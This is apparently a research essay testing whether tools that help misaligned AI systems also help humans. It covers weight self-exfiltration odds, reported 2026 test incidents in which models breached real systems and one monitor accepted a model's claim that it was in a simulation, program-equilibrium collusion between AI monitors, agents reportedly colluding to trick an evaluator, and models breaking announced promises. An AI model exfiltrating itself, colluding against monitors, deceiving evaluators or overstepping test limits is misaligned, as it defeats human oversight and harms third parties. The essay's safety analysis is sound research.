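If a system has 200 possible weaknesses, defenders close 98% of them (*q* = 0.02), and an attacker finds half of those left open (*r* = 0.5), then the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though only four weaknesses are open on average.

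Now suppose the developer first asks the model to search for weaknesses. If the model finds half of the open ones and the developer fixes those, *q* falls to 0.01, but the chance of a breach falls only to about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require closing about 99.5% of the original weaknesses, which would take eight such searches if each found half of what remained.

Repeated searches by one model are unlikely to be independent. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of their model to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise the copies might find the same bug hundreds of times. With that kind of overlap, later searches would add less than the calculation suggests. However, if the attacker is the same model, it will also tend to miss whatever the earlier searches missed. If it searched in exactly the same way every time, one search and repairs to everything it found would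 leave it nothing to use. The shared-technology argument is strongest here, but the protection would hold only against that model working with the same tools and for the same time, and a stronger successor might find what it had missed.

The developer also needs the model to report every weakness it finds, and a model that was planning to copy itself out could leave one unreported. The developer could give the job to an older model that it trusted more. But if the older model found only 30% of the open weaknesses, the stronger model would still have about a 75% chance of getting out.

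Weaknesses are often not independent of each other either, because many can share one cause. Suppose a single setting leaves all 200 open with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves them all closed. Each weakness is open as often as before, but the chance of a breach falls from 87% to 2%. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

Shared causes of failure weaken defenses that rely on several layers. If an attacker had to get through three independent layers, each like the system in the example, its chance of success would be about 65%. Halving *q* in every layer would cut that to about 25%, a much larger reduction than with a single layer. One faulty setting that opened all three layers together would cancel the benefit.

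### Break-ins during tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models had reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

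All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, Claude was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

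None of this amounts to self-exfiltration. A model's weights are normally stored on different servers from the test machine where it runs commands, so an internet connection on that machine does not give the model a copy of itself. To copy itself out, it would have to get into the developer's protected servers, move a very large file and find computers able to run it. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. But it judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to finish the exercise.

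The incidents show a problem with asking a model to search for ways out. The tests were meant to measure attacking skill, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is standard for such tests. Developers who use a new model to test their defences must let it practise breaking in before they have fixed the weaknesses it is supposed to find.

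Models can find the kind of mistake that caused the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes recent tests in the company's own *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment for running programs. It reports no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but models did use several misconfigurations. A model asked to inspect the partner's environment might well have noticed the open connection. If so, the defenders had the ability they needed but did not use it in time.

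Anthropic used Claude to look for further incidents. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a relevant set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by an initial filter. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. Stolen model weights could be copied almost anywhere in that time.

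Faster detection would help more. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate set of monitors that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation and the monitor accepted this. So an AI defender can be capable enough for the job and still fail because it accepts what the system it is monitoring writes.

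### Proof instead of search

Formal verification could remove the attacker's advantage, because a proof covers every case within its specification. The defender no longer has to find each flaw before the attacker does. A proof reduces *q* to zero for every weakness it covers. If proofs ruled out 190 of the 200 weaknesses and the other ten stayed the same, the chance of a breach would fall from 87% to about 10%.

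Until recently such proofs were too expensive for most software. The best-known one covers seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project started from existing test programs, which developers normally run on huge numbers of random inputs to look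 for crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on *any* input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so ordinary testing could not cover them all. Claude also patched bugs it found.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer project look somewhat better than it is, because engineers proved that seL4 does what its specification requires, a much stronger result than showing that a program does not crash. Even so, the cost has fallen a lot. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project, 5,000 times as many as seL4 needed.

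Nobody has to read those lines, because a machine checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that when the check rejects a proof, the AI can try again. The check also deals with the dishonest searcher, because it rejects any proof that skips a case. The model could still refuse to finish a proof or pretend that it was too hard, but the developer would then know which software remained unproved.

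Other projects come closer to what an AI developer would need. In August 2026, the company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4, on a widely used type of processor, stops a program from learning information it has no permission to see. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported AI-written proofs of key security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so they do not depend on a simplified copy of the program.

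### What the proofs leave out

Every proof describes a model of a machine. Claude's proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a processor and operating system that behave as described. They use RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete program on x86, so such proofs are starting to reach the more common design. A physical fault or an undocumented flaw in a processor could still make these assumptions false.

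The specification can also be wrong, in which case a program can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write code together with a proof that it is correct. They found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification and its assumptions.

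In Chaudhuri and colleagues' project, about 6.5 million lines of proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A computer checks the proofs automatically, but people still have to judge whether those 26,000 lines correctly describe the real machine and the security that users need. That is far less work than reading the proofs, though a single mistake in those lines could undermine all the proofs.

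Proofs about individual programs would not have prevented the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, because the way someone had set up the tests caused them. The developer would have needed a separate guarantee about the whole environment, for example that no traffic could reach the internet. A proof about software also doesn't cover employees, and two of Leike's three routes go through them. Developers also might not use verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this obstacle alongside high costs and missing tools, and AI can do more about those two.

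Still, keeping weights in place is much easier to specify than alignment, which does not yet have a requirement as precise as "no copy of this file leaves these machines." Enforcing that requirement is harder than it sounds, because a model's answers constantly have to leave the machines, and a model that controlled a server could send pieces of the file out with them.

The size of the weights gives defenders another advantage. If the weights fill one terabyte and a separate device lets the servers send out at most 10 gigabytes a day, sending out a full copy takes at least 100 days, even if the model controls every server behind the device. Text answers are small, so this limit need not interrupt ordinary use. The developer could then concentrate on verifying one simple device and detecting a theft in progress. It would still have to stop employees from carrying out a copy of the weights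 on a disk.

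## Whether tools that let AIs trust each other would let humans trust AIs

A model that cannot get its weights out on its own might manage it with help from other AI systems. The helpers would need a *credible commitment* that they would receive their share of the gains. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible, harmful to whoever made it, or visible in advance. People rely on contracts and courts for this, but AI systems might be able to show each other their code.

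People who make the shared-technology argument reply that humans could read the code too. Here T is a tool that lets AI systems check each other's promises, and S is the same tool, which people would use to decide which systems to run.

### Why the systems would need to trust each other

Suppose a company has two AI systems, A and B, monitor each other, and both have aims the company would reject. Each can report the other or keep quiet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat collusion of this kind as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. With their payoffs, A's first, the game looks like this:

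| | B keeps quiet | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A reports B** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gains a point by reporting, whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B keeps quiet, and 0 instead of −1 if B reports. B is in the same position, so both report and each gets 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had kept quiet.

Game theorists call keeping quiet *cooperating* and reporting *defecting*. They usually regard cooperation as the good outcome, but here it means colluding against the company. The company is safe only while the two systems cannot trust each other.

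### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of such games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then makes its player's move. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by switching to a different program while the other's stayed the same.

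The simplest cooperative example is a program that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

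CliqueBot only compares its own source code with the other program's, which would be just as easy if the code were too complicated for anyone to understand. People could make the same comparison, but they would learn only whether the two programs were identical. AI systems could therefore trust each other without people learning anything about their aims.

This kind of trust is fragile, because a copy with one extra space is treated as a different program. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate more widely. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for a proof instead of simulating the other program because two programs that simulate each other could go on forever.

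When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb determines which one occurs. Let X be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let Y be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Let □X mean "there is a proof of X".

1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So □X implies Y, and □Y implies X.
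2. If there are proofs of both X and Y, then both are true. So (□X and □Y) implies (X and Y).
3. A proof of "X and Y" yields a proof of each part. So □(X and Y) implies (□X and □Y).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give: □(X and Y) implies (X and Y).
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system of logic containing basic arithmetic can prove "□Z implies Z", it can prove Z. Taking Z to be "X and Y", the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate.

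Two FairBots cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. They can do this even when they are written in different programming languages. No program can exploit a FairBot whose logic proves only true statements.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots whose proof search is limited will defect if the limit is too low to complete any proof, but cooperate if it is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this kind of cooperation now has a machine-checked proof. Duclaux and colleagues produced it, using language models to write most of its roughly 159,000 lines.

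FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so scores one point less than it could by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate. People who had to trust AI systems they couldn't check would be in much the same position as those exploited programs.

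If people could read the same proofs, they would learn how A and B would treat each other. That would expose the plot and let the company replace both systems, so the shared-technology argument would hold for this threat. But the proofs would not show what either system wanted or how it would behave when no other AI was involved.

### Knowing which program is running

The theorems assume that each program receives the other's true code. In practice, an AI would have to find out what code another AI was running on a physical machine. Participants in an online discussion of this problem pointed out that the other AI could tamper with the device used to read its memory, replace the code after the inspection or run a second program elsewhere. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also notes that program equilibrium has problems when players cannot fully inspect code or can change it afterward.

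One participant suggested using up the other AI's spare computing power so that it had none left for a secret program. If it has 100 units and the agreed program needs 60, the inspector could make it use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. But the inspector would have to know the total, and another participant objected that a clever AI might find a faster way to do the work.

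Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where inspection fails completely, so each player can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that if neither player randomises, the possible stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so A and B both report. Testing a program on sample inputs does not solve the problem if the program can tell the tests from the real interaction. Human testers face the same difficulty with AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

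People are better placed than AI systems to know which program is running. A developer controls its own servers and knows which weights it loaded, while an AI at a rival company would normally have to take someone's word for it. But a developer can know which weights are running and still not know what the system will do.

In the same discussion, one participant proposed that people demand much stronger evidence, by requiring an AI to "fold itself up" into a program that ran on a single chip with no outside connection and was easy to prove things about. People could shut down any AI that refused. The participant thought that an AI willing to do this would already be fairly well aligned, and suspected that the problem was "alignment-complete", meaning that solving it would amount to solving alignment. Another participant agreed that this was nearly true if the AI also verifiably deleted every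 other copy of itself and every system it controlled, but doubted that AI systems would generally deal with each other this way.

The shared-technology argument would be close to correct if AIs had no other way to trust each other. But AIs may need far less certainty than people do. Suppose an AI, A, must either commit to keeping quiet or accept that both it and another AI, B, will report, which is worth 0 to A. If A commits, it gets 2 if B also keeps quiet and −1 if B reports. If A thinks B will keep quiet with probability *p*, committing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 whenever *p* is above one third. A one-in-three chance that a powerful AI is safe, however, should not be enough for any company to release it.

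### Whether people could read the code as well

In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai suggests that two AI systems could avoid inspecting each other by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they own to it. Each would only have to check the new system while they were building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

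Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among much more capable machines if the same laws kept the peace among the machines and protected human property. Dai replied that machines that could merge would not need those laws. Merging could also put safer designs at a disadvantage, because an AI that lets people shut it down could not easily merge with one that doesn't.

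Commenters doubted that anyone could separate an AI's goals from the rest of its neural network to average them. One added that software able to copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and escape punishment more easily than a person could. Dai answered that if some AI systems did have separable goals, they could outcompete the others by merging.

In 2023 Jonathan Paulson used the shared-technology argument against the idea that AI systems will trust each other by reading each other's code. Paulson argued that this would require far better interpretability than exists now. An AI could instead run a copy of another AI in a sandbox to see how it behaves, but this would be hard for the same reasons it is hard for people. For instance, the copy might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

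This is a good reply if AI systems and people are about equally good at understanding neural networks. The reply is weaker if AI systems are much better at this, or if they rely on simple programs they have written for the purpose. Until recently, such programs were hard for other programs to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three ignored the code and played at random.

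Language models can now read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and removed the comments, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better.

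Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, a model could read its opponent's previous program. The programs analysed the opponent's code mostly in the first round and later relied more on how earlier games had gone. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, but readable code did not reliably favour honest players either. In a simulation of which types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while purely self-interested models displaced both in a game where players collected coins on a grid.

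People could also read these short Python programs, so the experiments fit the shared-technology argument in one respect. But each program determines only the moves in one game, so neither people nor other models could use it to learn what the model that wrote it would do elsewhere.

In points 34 and 35 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that people "can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences" and so cannot take part in agreements between them. In a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that all have different goals, he expects the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with people.

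In one of his examples, a system with a hidden goal of making staples designs molecular machines, and another with a hidden goal of making paperclips checks the designs for danger. Even without knowing the checker's goal, the designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design.

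Machine-checked proofs would help people trust an AI's promise only if someone can state that promise precisely. Yudkowsky also says that superintelligences could reason about "probability distributions over" each other's code. If they can predict each other well enough without seeing the exact code, showing people the code would not enable people to make the same predictions.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky accepts part of the shared-technology argument. He says that if people understood AI systems well enough to join such agreements, they would not need to set several systems against each other. They could negotiate with a single one or, better, build one they knew would cooperate. He agrees that this ability would make people much safer, but objects that they won't have it.

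### Keeping AI systems from colluding

Drexler, who proposed the active shields against nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding without understanding the systems' goals. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people should use AI as a collection of separate services rather than as a single agent. One section, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts, argues that people can "readily" avoid collusion among systems that answer questions.

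Drexler recommends having several different systems propose answers and others look for faults in them, so that any one critic can expose a plot. He also recommends giving the systems competing objectives, no memory of earlier tasks, and only the information each needs for its own task, so that they know little about their wider situation. A system that cannot remember past favours, or tell which other systems it is dealing with, would find it hard to make or keep a bargain.

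As with repeated inspections, adding critics helps only if they don't all respond the same way. Drexler's plan therefore depends on the systems being different, so a company that runs one model everywhere loses most of the benefit.

Yudkowsky answers that it takes "a certain hubris" to expect 20 much smarter entities to defect when they would all do better by cooperating. He adds that they might find a strategy people had not thought of. Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that Yudkowsky is imagining minds with lasting goals rather than systems that perform tasks.

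Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems would stop someone else from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposes using them to design and test physical defences, so that stronger systems could plan anything "with limited effect". Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether systems weak enough to be kept from cooperating would be useful enough to protect people from stronger ones.

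Duclaux and colleagues provide some support for limiting what AI systems know about each other. They simulated populations in which eight kinds of program met at random and the more successful kinds became more common. When the programs could read each other's full code, every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation. When they had only partial information about their opponents, cooperation generally rose with the amount of information. The programs were small and designed by hand, so the results do not show how capable models would behave.

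The results do suggest that people could benefit from having access to tools that AIs can't use. If a company used good interpretability tools on its AI systems without letting the systems use them on each other, T would give people S without enabling the plot. But the company would have to keep the tools away from systems that may be doing much of its interpretability research, and it could do little about what copies of a model already know about each other.

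### Promises that don't depend on reading code

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways AI systems might make their promises credible. It covers promises between AI systems and mostly leaves out promises to humans, but one can ask what humans would gain from each method.

| Method | Why another AI would believe the promise | What people would gain |
|---|---|---|
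| Transparent design | It can read how the system makes decisions | Possibly the same insight, if they can follow it |
| Arbitrator | A far more capable system vouches for the promise | Insight only if they can use and trust the arbitrator |
| Network of trust | A system it already trusts vouches for the promise | Little, unless they trust someone in the network |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism will act whatever its owner later wants | Knowledge of the device but not of its owner |
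| Delegation | The system sends an agent whose incentives favour keeping the promise | Knowledge of the agent, if they can watch its training |
| Repeated dealing | Breaking the promise would cost future business | A record of past behaviour |

Only transparent design closely fits the shared-technology argument, and Leskelä doubts it will come early. Systems built with current methods may be as opaque to each other as human brains are to people. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read so they could make more deals. But an inspector would still not know whether such a system had secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection.

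An arbitrator might need to be vastly more capable than the systems it judged. Leskelä points out that biologists know all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and how they connect, but still mostly can't explain how the neurons produce the worm's behaviour. If an arbitrator could judge the systems, people would want to ask it what those systems intended towards humans. They would first have to know that the arbitrator was honest, which is the same problem they hoped it would solve for the other systems.

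Copies of one model may need neither inspection nor an arbitrator. Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument that two very similar reasoners in the same situation will make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Suppose A believes B will match its choice with probability *s*, whichever choice A makes. On average, keeping quiet is then worth 2*s* − (1 − *s*), or 3*s* − 1, and reporting is worth 3(1 − *s*), so keeping quiet is better when *s* is more than two thirds.

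Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way, since A's decision does not cause B's. An AI might do so anyway. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. People could not trust an AI on this basis, because no AI is a near-copy of a human decision-maker.

AI systems may also cooperate without any bargain. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that AI agents worked together to trick the evaluator in the incidents in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. Some agents reportedly ended their own runs to get information for others. This looked irrational for each agent considered alone. The agents may have shared an aim, in which case a better tool for checking promises would not have mattered.

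Repeated interaction also requires no insight into the other party, but it is a poor basis for a takeover plot. Suppose A and B play the game above repeatedly, and each round is followed by another with probability *d*. If betrayal ends all future cooperation, always cooperating is worth 2/(1 − *d*) on average and betraying at once is worth 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as betraying only if *d* is at least one third. Leskelä notes that agents may be honest while the stakes are low and then defect when they are high, especially if the winner can eliminate the others. After a successful takeover, an AI might face no further rounds. The same reasoning applies to people who trust an AI because it has behaved well so far.

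Two AI systems that build a joint successor must know how to give a new system a chosen goal, which people cannot do if they have not solved alignment. Learning the method could help people greatly. But the two systems need only convince each other, and they could do so with methods that people could not follow.

The shared-technology argument therefore fails for several of these methods, because AI systems could trust each other without a tool that would reveal their aims to people. Defenders would need other measures, such as using different models or keeping them apart. Hidden messages could also make it harder for people to notice coordination as it gradually improves, which some sceptics of AI takeover expect them to do.

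### Agreements between people and AI systems

The same tools might let people make agreements with an AI that does not share their aims. In the example above, the company could offer A something in return for reporting B. A more ambitious agreement might offer an AI a share of future resources if it reveals its aims and does not try to take over. If people could verify that the AI would keep its side of such an agreement, they could be safe without solving alignment.

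The AI would also have to believe that people will keep their promises. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 30% chance of taking everything by force and gets nothing if it fails. People offer it 40% of everything in return for peace. If the AI wants as much as possible on average, it will prefer the offer only if it thinks the chance that people will keep their promise is above 75%, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If it puts that chance at 50%, the offer is worth only 20% of everything to it, and it would do better to fight.

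People have no source code to show, and although they can sign contracts and pass laws, a later government could repeal the laws, and an AI has no obvious way to sue its makers. Each side might instead delegate part of the decision to something simple enough for the other to check. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying "subagents that are bound to auditable instructions". People could do the same, for instance by giving a small program control of a payment to release once the AI meets stated conditions.

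Each side would then inspect a small program instead of the whole of the other party. Leskelä warns, however, that an intelligent agent can still cheat by arranging the surroundings of a simple device. An AI might meet every condition the program checks while preparing to seize the computers it runs on.

The instructions could even be in ordinary language. Glass ran a tournament of nine written strategies for deciding whether to share a sum of money with another player or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and applied them. The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return came first, and eight of the nine strategies, including itself, shared with it. The strategy of always keeping all the money came last, and only one strategy shared with it. Always sharing came second to last because several other strategies penalised it for sharing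 with players who would keep everything.

A person could write any of these strategies and understand the others. But the players could not depart from what they had written, because the judge applied the text for them. An agreement with a real AI would need something to apply its terms in the same way.

An AI's announcement of what it will do is not enough to establish trust. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games for ten rounds each. The models planned in private, announced a move and then made one. Where deception was most common, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and one side consistently lost points as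 a result.

Anyone who could read the private plans would have predicted most of these deceptions. This somewhat supports the shared-technology argument, although a model might plan differently if it knew people were reading its plans.

Better commitments would also make threats more credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each does so before it can check what the other has done, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. An AI could make the same kind of demand of people. Leskelä expects threats to be harder to make credible than cooperative promises when checking takes effort from both sides, because the target can refuse to take part. The exceptions are simple automatic devices, which a target can understand without the owner's help. These devices are better suited to threats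 than to complicated agreements.

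## Whether a model that can verify its successor gives humans the same power

Even an AI with no rival can face a problem of trust when it rewrites its own code or trains a replacement, because the result may not pursue its goals. *Self-verification* means establishing what its own goals are, or that a changed version of itself will keep them. The AI may also have reason to verify a *successor*, a new system that it helps to build.

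Many accounts of AI catastrophe begin with an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved version is even better at it, and the cycle soon produces a superintelligence that nobody can control. The shared-technology reply is that a misaligned AI would risk losing its own goals at every step, so it would have to solve alignment first. Here T is the ability to build a more capable system with chosen goals, and S is the same ability held by humans.

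*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that a capable agent that knows alignment is hard will not willingly build something more powerful that might not share its goals. It concludes that a rapid takeoff by a misaligned AI is impossible unless people build an AI that is both misaligned and able to solve alignment. The risk of such a takeoff then depends on how likely people are to build one.

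### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest answer in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), first written in May 2023. The paper refers to AI systems' fears and reasons only as shorthand for how a capable, goal-seeking system would act.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new system starts taking apart the computers its creator runs on, because they contain steel. When the paper-clip AI tries to switch it off, the steel AI destroys it. People would make the same mistake as the paper-clip AI if they built a superintelligence they could not align.

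The paper-clip AI might instead give the new system a copy of its own *objective function*, the formula that scored its performance in training. But if the formula rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two are competitors, and the newer one is stronger. Exact copies of the AI could come into conflict for the same reason.

The two systems could share a score, so that neither gains at the other's expense. Salib thinks this would still fail, because an AI may not value what its objective function measures. Training rewards anything that tends to raise the score, so an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same score might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but an AI that values bending would consider the change a disaster.

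Researchers have observed this kind of error, called *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

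To pass on its real goals, an AI would have to find them among the billions of numbers in its network. People face the same obstacle when they try to read an AI's goals, and Salib concludes that alignment is about as hard for AI systems as for people.

### The six orders of arrival

Whether an AI would hold back depends on three abilities. It must be able to improve itself, or it has no choice to make. It must be able to see the risk, or it has no reason to stop. And if it can align the improved version, it can go ahead safely. Salib lists the six orders in which these abilities could arrive and says how dangerous each looks for humans:

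| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself to the limit without stopping | High |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
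| Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Easier abilities should generally arrive before harder ones. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest, because an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement takes the same understanding plus expertise in AI research. Alignment comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also aligned, so anyone looking for an aligned design would probably find several unaligned ones first.

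Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment, which fits this ranking. The most likely order is therefore the third in the table, in which an AI sees the risk, becomes able to improve itself, and then waits to do so.

Salib then considers the possibility that this ranking is wrong and AI systems are likely to solve alignment before they can improve themselves. Alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should solve alignment very soon, which Salib says would be "excellent news for humanity".

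This is a subtler form of the shared-technology argument. Most versions require people to obtain the technology, but here the AI could keep its method secret. Its success would be evidence that the problem was easy, so people could expect to solve it themselves.

If AI systems usually solved alignment before they could see the risk, they would have to be doing so without trying. Salib suggests that intelligent systems might all discover the same moral truths and adopt them, which would be safe if those truths matched human values. In the remaining case, self-improvement is easier than seeing the risk, and Salib rates the danger as moderate or high.

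### Whether alignment is equally hard for AI systems and people

The "excellent news" depends on two assumptions about difficulty. One is that difficulty runs along a single scale, so a system that can solve hard problems can also solve easier ones. Salib acknowledges that such a scale may not exist but points out that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way.

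This shows that abilities tend to improve together, but not that they arrive in a fixed order. Anthropic's models became good at attacking Firefox in a single generation, and the ability to align a successor could jump ahead in the same way.

The other assumption is that each task is as hard for an AI as it is for people. Suppose people can solve any problem with a difficulty of up to 10. They can improve AI, which has a difficulty of 9, but they can't give an AI human goals, which has a difficulty of 15. For an AI, improving itself might also be a 9, while passing on its own goals might be only a 7. The AI could then align a successor before it could build one, but people would be no closer to giving an AI human goals. The AI's ability to align a successor would be good news for people only if the two alignment tasks were about equally hard.

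The AI's task may be easier than the human one. It could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself, delete the failures and keep backups. It already has the goals it would pass on, whereas people have to get theirs into a system that starts without them. Its goals may also be simpler than human values and so easier to check. If so, the need to verify a successor would hold back an AI with human-like goals more than one whose goal was to make paper clips.

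These advantages are uncertain. Goals that arose by accident in training may be complex and hard to find. A modified copy with different goals would also have a reason to hide them from its creator, just as a misaligned AI has a reason to hide its goals from people.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives some support to the idea that the two tasks are similar. It argues that the first AI systems to attempt alignment would face a problem "quite similar to our own", because they could start with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves. They might even use the same training methods as people. But the essay argues that if alignment turns out to be easy for people, it may be easy for AI too. Salib needs the reverse, that a problem AI systems find easy will also be easy for people. This is a weaker inference, because the AI systems may have advantages that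 people lack.

Salib concedes that people could still lose the race. If developers push AI to superhuman levels themselves, those systems would probably solve alignment before people did and then build stronger systems that did not share human interests. Salib says the same could happen if people ran millions of human-level systems and let them work together freely. The reassurance therefore applies only while AI systems are roughly as capable as people and do not have an enormous advantage in numbers.

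### Improving without solving alignment

An AI could also make itself more powerful with little risk to its goals by running on faster chips, gathering more data or using better tools. Salib accepts that better hardware is a "relatively limited and low-risk" improvement, but expects people to notice if an AI has to build a chip factory. An AI might rent or steal computing power instead. Salib also objects that a mind running thousands of times faster might come to behave very differently. That may be true, but doubling the speed seems much safer and would still help the AI do alignment research.

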